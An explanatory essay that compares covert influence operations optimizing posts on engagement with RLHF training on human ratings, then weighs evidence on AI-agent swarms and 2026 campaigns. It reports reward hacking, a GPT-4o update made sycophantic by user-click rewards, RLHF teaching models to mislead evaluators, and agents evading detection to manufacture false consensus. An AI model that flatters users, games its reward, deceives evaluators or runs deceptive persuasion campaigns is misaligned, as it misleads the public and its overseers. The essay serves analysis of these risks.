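# Optimizing persuasive content on engagement feedback, compared with training AI on human ratings

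## Two ways of learning from human reactions

An influence operation is an organized attempt to shape what people think or talk about while hiding who is behind it. Governments, politicians, commercial firms and fringe groups have all run them, largely on social media, where operators can see how many reactions each post gets. Some use those counts to decide what to publish next. Companies that build AI chatbots also learn from human reactions. They ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Both practices turn people's reactions into a score and try to raise it, and both can go wrong when the score doesn't match what it is meant to measure.

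In the first of two invented cases, an operator who runs accounts under false names checks the statistics for yesterday's ten posts. Nine drew a few dozen views each. The tenth, an angry complaint about a local hospital, drew several thousand, and strangers shared it. The operator then writes three more complaints about hospitals.

To train a model on human ratings, a laboratory has contractors compare two of the model's answers to a chatbot user's question. If both answers are correct, a contractor may pick the one that is warmer and slightly longer. The laboratory collects many thousands of these choices and later trains the model to write more answers like the ones contractors picked.

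Each case contains a feedback loop, a cycle of publishing, measuring the response and changing the next output because of it. Measuring alone does not complete the loop. An operator who puts the statistics in a monthly client report but keeps publishing as before has learned nothing from them. There is dispute over how many real operators change their output based on what they measure.

The term "influence operation" has no agreed definition. A literature review in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, which the Carnegie Endowment (2019) lists among its research, found no common terminology across industry, government and the media, and *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) reports the same problem. Facebook defines influence operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". This definition doesn't mention concealment, although the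 more than 150 operations Facebook removed in roughly four years from 2017 were covert. Concealment is the more useful test, because an influence operation can consist entirely of true statements posted under invented identities, while a party that posts misleading claims under its own name is campaigning.

### What a platform records about a post

Engagement is a platform's count of how people react to a post, through views, clicks, likes, shares, comments and follows. According to *Post and Video Activity Dashboards*, a help page from X (formerly Twitter), the owner of a post can see its impressions, likes, replies, reposts and link clicks, and how many people followed the account directly from it. Twitter's *About your activity dashboard* defines an impression as one instance of the platform serving the post in someone's timeline or search results. X uses "engagements" only for clicks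 anywhere on the post and divides them by impressions to get an engagement rate, so 120 engagements on 4,000 impressions give a rate of 3 percent. The figures usually appear within seconds but can take up to 36 hours to settle.

These counts measure less than they appear to. A reply that calls the author a liar counts the same as one that agrees. Unfolding a long post to read the rest counts as an engagement, as does a like. An impression means that X displayed the post on a screen, whether or not anyone read it. Nothing on the list records whether readers believed the post, remembered it a week later or changed their minds because of it. People who share an angry post about a hospital may already have been angry about the hospital. Measuring the post's effect would require questioning both its readers and comparable people who never saw it. An operator can learn more from reading the replies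 than from counting them, but the few people who reply are seldom typical of those who scroll past.

Platforms still encourage account holders to use reactions to past posts when choosing what to post next. X suggests that they learn what resonates and then post similar content. Its developer documentation, *Engagement API*, lists uses for the data that include finding which types of post succeed, so as to publish them more often, and comparing campaigns "as a tool for A/B testing". X gives this advice openly, and it is meant for shops and charities.

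A strict A/B test shows two versions to comparable groups of people to see which gets the better response. Making the groups comparable is the hard part. Yesterday's ten posts covered different subjects and went out at different hours to whoever happened to be looking. The hospital post may have spread because of its tone, because the hospital was in the news, or because one person with a large following saw it early. Randomly assigning people to versions rules out those last two explanations. Much of what people call testing on social media just compares past posts without random assignment, so it can't rule them out.

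A bandit algorithm keeps testing several versions while showing the ones that seem to be doing better more often. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. A news site with four headlines for one article might begin by showing each to a quarter of its visitors. By evening, most visitors might see the leading headline, while a few still see the other three in case the early lead was luck. In an ordinary A/B test, the site picks a winner at the end, whereas a bandit algorithm uses early results to change what visitors see while the test is still running.

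### How a laboratory trains on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Later work treats OpenAI's version as the standard recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which answered requests. Laboratories have since added a good deal around this recipe, but its steps are still the ones that Lambert (2025) describes as canonical in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps up to date.

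Before any rating begins, the laboratory needs a model that can answer prompts. To build this starting model, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

The starting model then writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert points out that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. He also cautions that the preferred answer only has to be better than the others shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

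Next comes the reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons by assuming that the gap between two answers' numbers fixes the odds that a person prefers one to the other. For answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted probability that a person will choose one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point about 73 percent, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

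The reward model exists because the next stage of training needs far more scores than people could supply at an affordable price. It imperfectly approximates human judgments that are themselves inconsistent. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into groups and trained reward models on some of the groups. The models correctly predicted the preferences of people in those groups 72 percent of the time and of the people left out 70 percent of the time, which is about as well as one contractor predicts another. At that accuracy, the reward model can still score many answers highly that a careful reader would not.

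The laboratory then trains the language model against the reward model. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human judgments. The team calls the set-up a "bandit environment" because each round consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. The headline test is described in the same terms, but there a news site only chooses among four fixed headlines, whereas RLHF changes the model that writes the answers.

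If the reward were all that counted, the language model might drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives this as the reason for a penalty on moving away from the starting model. What training maximizes, on average over prompts and answers, is

reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the current model / its probability under the starting model).

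The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice, developers compute it for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the current model gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the starting model gave it 0.05. The ratio is ten, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, and choosing that token reduces the reward by 2.3 times β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. The penalty makes sense because the reward model learned from the kind of answers the starting model writes, and its scores are less reliable for answers that differ greatly from those.

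A laboratory can repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the improved model, fitting a new reward model and training again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats the whole procedure as such a cycle. The cycle can be slow. Lambert describes a typical contract for human comparisons as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, whereas a post's statistics reach its author in seconds.

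Training on human ratings produces answers that people like, although ratings can also mislead. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's.

Paid comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Chat products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, which are more like a platform's likes than contractors' judgments are. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding these clicks as an extra reward for an update to its GPT-4o model. This was one of several changes that together probably made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with people at the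 expense of accuracy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Laboratories also use other AI models as judges. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, and gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but less biased, while AI data is consistent but biased. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on the code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that even these checks are proxies for a broader goal, because a model that guesses the right answer and invents the reasoning earns the same reward as one that worked it out.

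### When the score stands in for the goal

All of these scores are proxies, measured quantities that someone optimizes in place of the real goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

The manager of a telephone helpline, for example, wants callers' problems solved but cannot observe that directly, so she pays employees a bonus based on how many calls they finish per hour. This helps at first, because staff chat less and more callers get through. Then some employees notice that they can also finish a call by transferring the caller elsewhere or hanging up on anything complicated. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy (here, the call count) in ways that do not serve the real goal. The count keeps rising, but callers ring back two or three times,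 and eventually each further rise leaves fewer problems solved. The stage at which further gains on the proxy harm the real goal is called overoptimization. Optimization pressure is how hard someone pushes to raise the proxy. Here it is the size of the bonus, and with a small bonus the helpline might never have reached overoptimization.

Wang and colleagues cite a narrower, formal definition of reward hacking, under which it occurs only when optimizing the proxy lowers performance on the true goal. This brings the term close to overoptimization. The looser sense is more convenient because a trick that raises the score without doing harm is still worth naming. Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains that in overoptimization the model does get better at earning the score, even on new examples,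 and the problem is what the score measures.

Luck accounts for part of the gap between proxy and goal, and it is the less worrying part. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following the usual bell curve. Then the share of a high scorer's lead that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and noise have equal variances, half of the top post's lead in score is luck on average, so an operator who imitates the best of yesterday's ten posts is partly copying chance results. In this simple model, a higher score still means higher quality on average, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if true quality falls while the score rises, noise of this well-behaved kind cannot be the whole explanation.

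Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of the human and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized answers against a smaller model, the large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell. One method of optimization was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, with pressure measured as KL distance from the starting model. The other was to sample many answers, up to 60,000 for one prompt, and keep the one the smaller model scored highest. Reinforcement learning covered far more KL distance for comparable effects, so KL distance can't be used to compare optimization pressure even between these two laboratory methods. There is no obvious unit for comparing either method with an operator who tries ten posts a day.

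### What is in dispute

People who study influence operations disagree about whether the operator's loop works. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI-controlled accounts may come to run millions of tiny A/B tests and spread the winning versions faster than any human team could. This is a projection, and the paper also cites the best-known evidence on the other side. In the 2016 Twitter campaign run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labor, which AI would help remove. A skeptic could conclude from the same figures that persuading strangers is hard however many versions one tries. Settling the disagreement would require knowing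 whether operators change what they publish because of their numbers, and whether content that draws engagement changes minds.

The other disagreement is over how far the comparison with RLHF holds. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summing up the research on proxies, concludes that the gap between a proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. On that view, a propagandist and a well-meaning laboratory will find the same weak points in human judgment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary RLHF, with no intent to deceive, raised evaluators' approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. One objection to the comparison is that a contractor paid to judge carefully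 is not a stranger scrolling past. Another is that a misleading post that spreads may be exactly what its author wanted, whereas a misleading answer is a defect to the laboratory that trained the model. The disagreement matters because laboratory experiments can check the true goal directly, which observers of a covert campaign can seldom do, but the results are evidence about campaigns only to the extent that the two processes are alike.

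## The view that automated feedback makes influence campaigns far more dangerous

The researchers most worried about automated feedback accept that past campaigns were often ineffective, but they argue that people ran those campaigns and people learn slowly. The main statement of this view is the article on AI-controlled accounts by Schroeder and colleagues, which *Science* published in its final form in January 2026. Its 22 authors include computer scientists and psychologists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. It is a policy article that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues don't attribute the Internet Research Agency's weak results in 2016 entirely to technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust.

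They write about what they call a malicious AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying their wording. The agents adapt in real time to engagement and other responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated scripted messages so that a platform's ranking software would show the messages to more people.

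This definition requires adaptation, so a huge network that ignores how people react is not a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, makes the same distinction and adds that a large volume of AI-generated political content is not enough to count as a swarm. Its scale of autonomy places agents that alter their messages in response to engagement one level below agents that also revise their own intermediate goals.

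### Five capabilities

Schroeder and colleagues name five advances that make swarms of AI agents possible. First, one operator could coordinate thousands of invented personas, each adapting to its surroundings and periodically synchronizing with a central system. Agents could also map social networks and tailor appeals to each community's beliefs. Because they can write much like people, they may escape detection methods that look for suspiciously similar behavior. They can also stay active around the clock for long periods, gradually shifting how a community talks.

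The remaining advance is continuous optimization. The authors write that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing" by collecting engagement data, cues from recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) and comments in plain language. They suggest that reinforcement-learning agents could run thousands of experiments an hour, adjusting content as they go and using the responses to infer how people intend to vote. Schroeder likewise says in a University of British Columbia release, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), that swarms iterate instead of repeating a script.

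An earlier preprint by Schroeder and colleagues describes how this might happen. In the near term, human operators would still steer, while the agents made limited changes "in context", meaning that an agent would read earlier results before writing its next post but the underlying model would stay the same. Over time, Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harvest their own "reward signals". If an operator used those signals to retrain the model, the procedure would be close to RLHF, with strangers' reactions in place of contractors' ratings. Researchers have tried something like this with simulated audiences. The preprint also states that even these systems cannot improve without measurable feedback.

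The other four capabilities matter partly because they would supply that feedback. A campaign with more accounts can try a message in more places, and accounts that a community has accepted get more reactions than unfamiliar ones do.

### How language models could change the economics

A language model can write thousands of versions of one message for very little money, so a campaign can compare far more versions than a team that writes ten posts a day. Some evidence that the quality does not drop comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia that adopted generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite it for the finding that such tools can expand output without making it less credible.

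Thousands of versions are useful only to someone who can find the good ones, and a bandit algorithm can do that. Suppose a museum's staff have written four headlines to get website visitors to open a page about a new dinosaur exhibition. A thousand people visit the site each day. On Monday the algorithm shows each headline to 250 of them. From Tuesday on, it shows whichever headline has the highest click rate so far to 700 visitors a day and each of the others to 100. The table gives each headline's clicks and the number of visitors who saw it.

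| Headline | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Click rate over four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dinosaur hall opens | 10 of 250 | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 3.8% |
| Meet a dinosaur the size of a chicken | 20 of 250 | 40 of 700 | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 6.3% |
| What did dinosaurs sound like? | 17 of 250 | 9 of 100 | 55 of 700 | 54 of 700 | 7.7% |
| Bring the family this weekend | 8 of 250 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 3.3% |

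The chicken headline wins on Monday, partly by luck, and gets most of Tuesday's visitors. A smaller share of them click, and its overall rate drops to 6.3 percent. The headline about sounds has reached 7.4 percent, so it takes over on Wednesday. The software could switch only because it had kept showing the trailing headlines to some visitors. Over the four days the museum gets 246 clicks. Showing all four headlines equally often would have produced about 211 at the final click rates. More refined bandit algorithms work on the same principle but move visitors gradually, depending on how certain the results are.

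Nobody at the museum has to understand why one headline works better, and the software doesn't record whether anyone who clicked bought a ticket. A language model could take the test beyond the original four headlines by writing new ones similar to the leading headline and dropping the worst.

When content is easy to produce, the main limit on testing it is how many people see it. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a headline that 5 percent of people click from one that 6 percent click takes roughly 8,000 viewers for each. A million tests that fine would take about 16 billion views. Large differences are much easier to detect, and fewer than 500 viewers per headline would be enough to tell 5 percent from 10. The "millions of micro-A/B tests" that Schroeder and colleagues envisage would therefore either look for large differences or mostly pick winners by chance. Schroeder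 and colleagues do specify that a swarm must have "sufficient signals", which an operator with a small audience would struggle to get.

Language models might stretch that resource in several ways, including by pooling results across accounts. A campaign can learn almost nothing from one account whose posts draw a few dozen views each, but a thousand such accounts that share their results give it tens of thousands of views to learn from. The periodic synchronization that Schroeder and colleagues describe would make such sharing routine. However, what works best on average across many communities may not work best in any one of them.

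Language models can also analyze what replies say, while platforms only count them. If a campaign drew thousands of replies, a human team could read only a sample, but a model could sort all of them by whether the writer agreed and what objection they raised. That would give the operator a better proxy for persuasion than the number of replies, though it would still leave out everyone who read the content without replying.

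The most speculative possibility is to test messages on an audience simulated by models before publishing anything. Researchers already simulate campaigns for defensive purposes. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates an entire AI-run campaign under controlled conditions so that researchers can inspect how it develops, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulated networks for testing detection methods. An operator's simulated audience would serve the same function as the reward model in RLHF, and it would presumably be vulnerable to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Messages chosen this way might appeal mainly to simulated readers, and the operator would find that out only by publishing them.

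### Why persuasion might not be the main danger

People who hold this view argue that a swarm can shift opinion even if no single post, however well tested, is persuasive. They worry most about "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. If agents raise the same theme in many unconnected communities and like one another's posts, a fringe opinion can look like a common one, and readers may then repeat it themselves.

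In this argument, operators use engagement as a score, and readers treat it as a sign of what others think. These uses can conflict. If an operator's agents like one another's posts, they inflate the count that is supposed to show how real people responded, so the operator has to subtract the agents' activity before learning from the count.

The paper also describes other harms, and feedback matters more to some of them than to others. In coordinated harassment, agents would adapt their abuse to how a journalist or politician responds, and the target might withdraw from public life before anyone could tell the campaign from ordinary criticism. The operator's real goal is to silence the target, and the operator can see whether that has happened. Harassment therefore largely avoids the gap between engagement and belief that makes persuasion so hard to optimize.

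Schroeder and colleagues also explain why well-meaning groups couldn't counter these campaigns just by running their own swarms. Platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty, so a system that optimizes for engagement will tend to find such posts. Groups with scruples are at a disadvantage because they won't use deception or impersonation. Platforms may be slow to help, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues propose several defenses, including constant monitoring for coordinated behavior and an international observatory.

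### What the authors document and what they forecast

Schroeder and colleagues say they distinguish documented trends from projections, and they mostly do. They cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs and in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. They point to deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect the text as training data. The network is one of the paper's firmest examples of a working automated operation, but engagement can hardly guide it because so few people visit the sites.

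The swarms, their self-optimization and most of the harms are forecasts. The paper calls the paths from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims" that may materialize, especially where platforms reward coordinated messaging. It adds that some countertrends, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets, might soften the effects. The preprint says reinforcement-learning agents "run thousands of messaging experiments per hour", while the *Science* version says more cautiously that they "could run" them. The preprint also acknowledges that field experiments find modest changes in attitude, if any.

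Jonas Kunst, one of the two lead authors, answers the charge of speculation in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear," he says, adding that coordinated AI systems lower the cost of influence. This is a reasonable defense of the claims about technology, and progress in AI since then has strengthened it. But it doesn't establish how much damage cheaper influence would do. If each additional attempt achieves very little, making attempts cheaper may not do much more damage overall.

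Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst go further in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, where they write that "this is not hypothetical" and offer several cases. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced network of 968 X accounts whose operators impersonated Americans. A 2025 analysis estimated that about a fifth of the accounts or posts in online conversations about major events were automated. A company called Doublespeed, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". These cases show that automated accounts are common and that at least one company offers the means to run them, but as the essay describes them, none shows accounts testing messages and learning from the results.

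The same essay mentions GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose case comes closer to the loop. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked internal documents and wrote that GoLaxy appears to use generative AI to create content that "adapts in real-time". The company seems to have targeted Taiwan and Hong Kong. If the description is accurate, at least one firm has tried to build what Schroeder and colleagues fear. But the documents may describe what the company hopes to sell, and adapting in real time could just as easily mean responding to the news as to engagement.

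According to UBC's release, which quotes the co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown on early warning signs, full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". But Menczer, another co-author, writes in The Conversation article *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that his team's evidence suggests the tactics are already in use. In 2023 he and his colleagues found more than a thousand accounts that posted AI-generated text to promote cryptocurrency scams. The release and Menczer can both be right, because operators can use parts of the method without running a full swarm. Of those parts, real-time learning from an audience has the least public evidence.

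### The campaigns reported in September 2026

On September 18, 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents in influence campaigns on social media. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), which carries the Anadolu news agency's account, describes operators building agents from freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated what the accounts said. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

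US officials considered the extent of the agents' work new, though fake accounts and AI-written posts were already familiar. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, reports that officials called this one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The Express Tribune says the agents handled "nearly the entire process". Officials and researchers called the campaigns relatively crude, but thought them significant because publicly available systems had automated work that used to need many people.

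The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticized the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. This is probably the network that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had described the month before. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), Meta said roughly 79,400 accounts followed the network and called the engagement "meaningful but limited". The operators also wrote to political figures and news outlets to propose joint content, without success.

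One of the Israeli campaigns involved IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran about 1,000 fake accounts and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of an election. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the company does not run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse AI models. He said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

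Neither newspaper's account describes agents changing what they posted because of the reactions they got. IntelEye's agents tried to raise engagement, which is different from learning from it. In an August report quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Meta described automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". Adapting content could mean responding to an audience, but it could also mean rewriting a post for another platform. So the campaigns support the forecast that agents can replace human labor, but they don't yet support the forecast that agents will learn faster than people do. Nobody has shown that these networks met Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm.

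The lack of reported learning is weak evidence that none took place. Outsiders can see the posts and the engagement, but not how the operator's systems decide what to post next. A network that had learned to post more memes would look much like one whose operator had favored memes from the start. Investigators would need the agents' instructions or internal records to tell the two apart.

Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that campaigns led by AI agents will probably become more common as the technology spreads. But Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, reports in *Cheap Tricks* that documented AI-enabled operations still reach few real people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) says AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of what these operations publish, but treats their effect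 on public opinion as an open question.

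## The view that most campaigns learn little and persuade few

Skeptics see the small audiences that Graphika reported as a lasting weakness. Operators need reactions to learn from, and most covert campaigns draw almost none. A campaign without an audience therefore can't use tests to build one.

More general doubts about these campaigns don't depend on this argument. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarizes an event where Professor Jacob Shapiro said that people often overstate the impact of online political influence campaigns. He saw little evidence of major effects, or of language models amplifying propaganda. Shapiro was judging results so far. The argument about missing reactions is a reason to expect poor results to continue even as the technology improves.

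### How many views a comparison takes

Suppose 2.0 percent of the people who see one version of a post respond to it, and 2.2 percent respond to another. The better version draws a tenth more responses, which any marketing department would be glad to have. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, a tester needs

views per version = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two response rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventions. The tester accepts a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one (the power). The same formula gives the earlier figure of roughly 8,000 viewers for telling 5 percent from 6.

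| Response rates | Views needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 2.0% and 2.2% | about 80,000 |
| 2.0% and 2.5% | about 14,000 |
| 2.0% and 3.0% | about 3,800 |
| 2.0% and 4.0% | about 1,100 |

A campaign with a few thousand views can detect when one version does twice as well as another, but it can't detect the small improvements that make up most fine-tuning.

Small tests help very little, even for an operator who doesn't need to meet these standards for a scientific journal and only has to choose tomorrow's post correctly more often than not. With 1,000 views for each version, the 2.2 percent version would draw more responses about 59 percent of the time, the 2.0 percent version would draw more about 35 percent of the time, and otherwise they would tie. An operator who always kept the winner would average a response rate of about 2.12 percent, against 2.10 percent for one who tossed a coin.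 Gains that small could add up over hundreds of rounds if the audience and the subject stayed the same, but a campaign that follows the news keeps changing its subject.

### What known networks receive

Two Six Technologies published one of the broadest measurements in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. Analysts trained machine-learning models to identify undeclared pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, and the typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. The company sells software for detecting covert accounts, so if anything it has a commercial reason to make them look more effective.

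Two Six Technologies' *Russian and Chinese malign influence actors are working smarter* reports that the median pro-China account made 17 posts a day in 2026. If an account posting at that rate gets one engagement per ten posts, confirming that a new style raises engagement by a fifth would take about 4,300 posts in each of the old and new styles, or nearly 17 months of posting. A style that doubled engagement would show up in about four weeks. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that engagements arrive independently, and real ones come in bursts.

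Older networks did no better. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six networks that Twitter removed in 2022 for targeting the US midterm elections. Twitter linked three to China and three to Iran. Together they posted 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which got no likes, while the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. An operator who averaged these results by topic would have ranked that tweet's topic far above most others, whatever the reason for its success.

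Covert accounts that promoted American interests also drew little engagement. Reason (2022) reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika examined several such operations. One addressed Russian speakers in Central Asia, and its Facebook posts commonly drew single-digit likes, with just ten passing 1,000 reactions.

Generative AI doesn't seem to have changed this much. Graphika reviewed well-documented operations that use it and found that they published faster and on a larger scale, but that the content was still poor. One network trying to hide its source published images bearing the logo of China's state broadcaster. Some operations had many views but little sign of an audience. At least 30 YouTube channels promoting pro-China material had gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, yet some of their videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came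 from fake accounts. An operator who measured only views would count those channels as a success.

Graphika and Two Six Technologies disagree about how operators use AI. Graphika describes large amounts of cheaply made content. Two Six Technologies found that accounts on X roughly halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while using more images and languages and behaving less like bots. The difference may come from what each company studied. Graphika looked at named operations across many platforms up to 2025, while Two Six Technologies looked at long-lived accounts on one platform. Engagement was low in both cases, which suggests that neither more nor better-looking content is enough to attract an audience.

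### Seven tweets from one prompt

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows unusually clearly what gets a post seen. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram and X. It named the case "Fish Food" because the ChatGPT accounts fed content to Rybar and to many accounts with no declared connection to it. One user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

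This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers vary one thing and leave others much the same. One model wrote all the tweets at the same time from the same instructions, but very different accounts posted them. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. The top tweet drew about 25 views per hundred followers, and the bottom one drew about 7. The top tweet therefore had more than 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but less than 4 times as many per follower.

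OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the tweets. Wording may still have made a difference, since the remaining gap could reflect the wording, the time of posting or X's ranking software. Nobody assigned the texts to accounts at random either, so whoever distributed them may have saved the best one for the largest account. Still, the effect of wording would have to be enormous to be noticeable beside a difference of more than 700 to 1 in followers.

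An operator who took the view counts at face value would credit a tweet's wording for views that came from the size of the account. If the top tweet had opened with a question and the bottom one with a statistic, questions would seem to beat statistics by thousands to one. The operator would then write more questions, and the next batch would appear to confirm the rule if the largest account posted a question again. Software that trained a model on raw view counts would make the same mistake faster, teaching the model to imitate whatever the big accounts posted.

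Collecting more views from the same account wouldn't solve the problem. The top tweet's 150,000 views look like plenty for telling 2.0 percent from 2.2, but they came largely through one account, and people who follow the same account tend to resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective views = views / [1 + (views − 1) × ρ],

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the responses of two people in the same audience. If ρ is only 0.01, then 150,000 views of a version on one account carry about as much information as 100 views by unrelated people. The correction matters when different versions go to different audiences, as the six tweets did. In a proper A/B test, chance decides who in a single audience sees which version, and the problem largely disappears.

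### Where the wider reach came from

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, with little visible response from real people. Anthropic placed it in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform.

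The widest authentic reach came through state media, including FM radio, satellite and shortwave broadcasts, and global television. These broadcasters already had audiences, and Claude mainly let a small staff produce more for them. Broadcasting also yields very little of the data that a feedback loop needs. A radio station gets no likes on a news bulletin, and it usually learns about its listeners from occasional surveys.

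Two other operations in OpenAI's report also got their reach from existing outlets. One defended a Russian spiritual leader facing a court case in Argentina, and the other praised Russia's role in Africa. Both got very little response on social media. The Argentine operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten engagements each, and OpenAI thought it was trying to create the appearance of engagement more than actual engagement. OpenAI still put both operations at the low end of Category Four, because news sites in Argentina and several African countries had published some of their articles. Fish Food reached only the top of Category Three, despite the tweet with 150,000 views, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify its content. The operators who got into the news needed a few editors to accept an article, and those decisions don't produce statistics that anyone could optimize.

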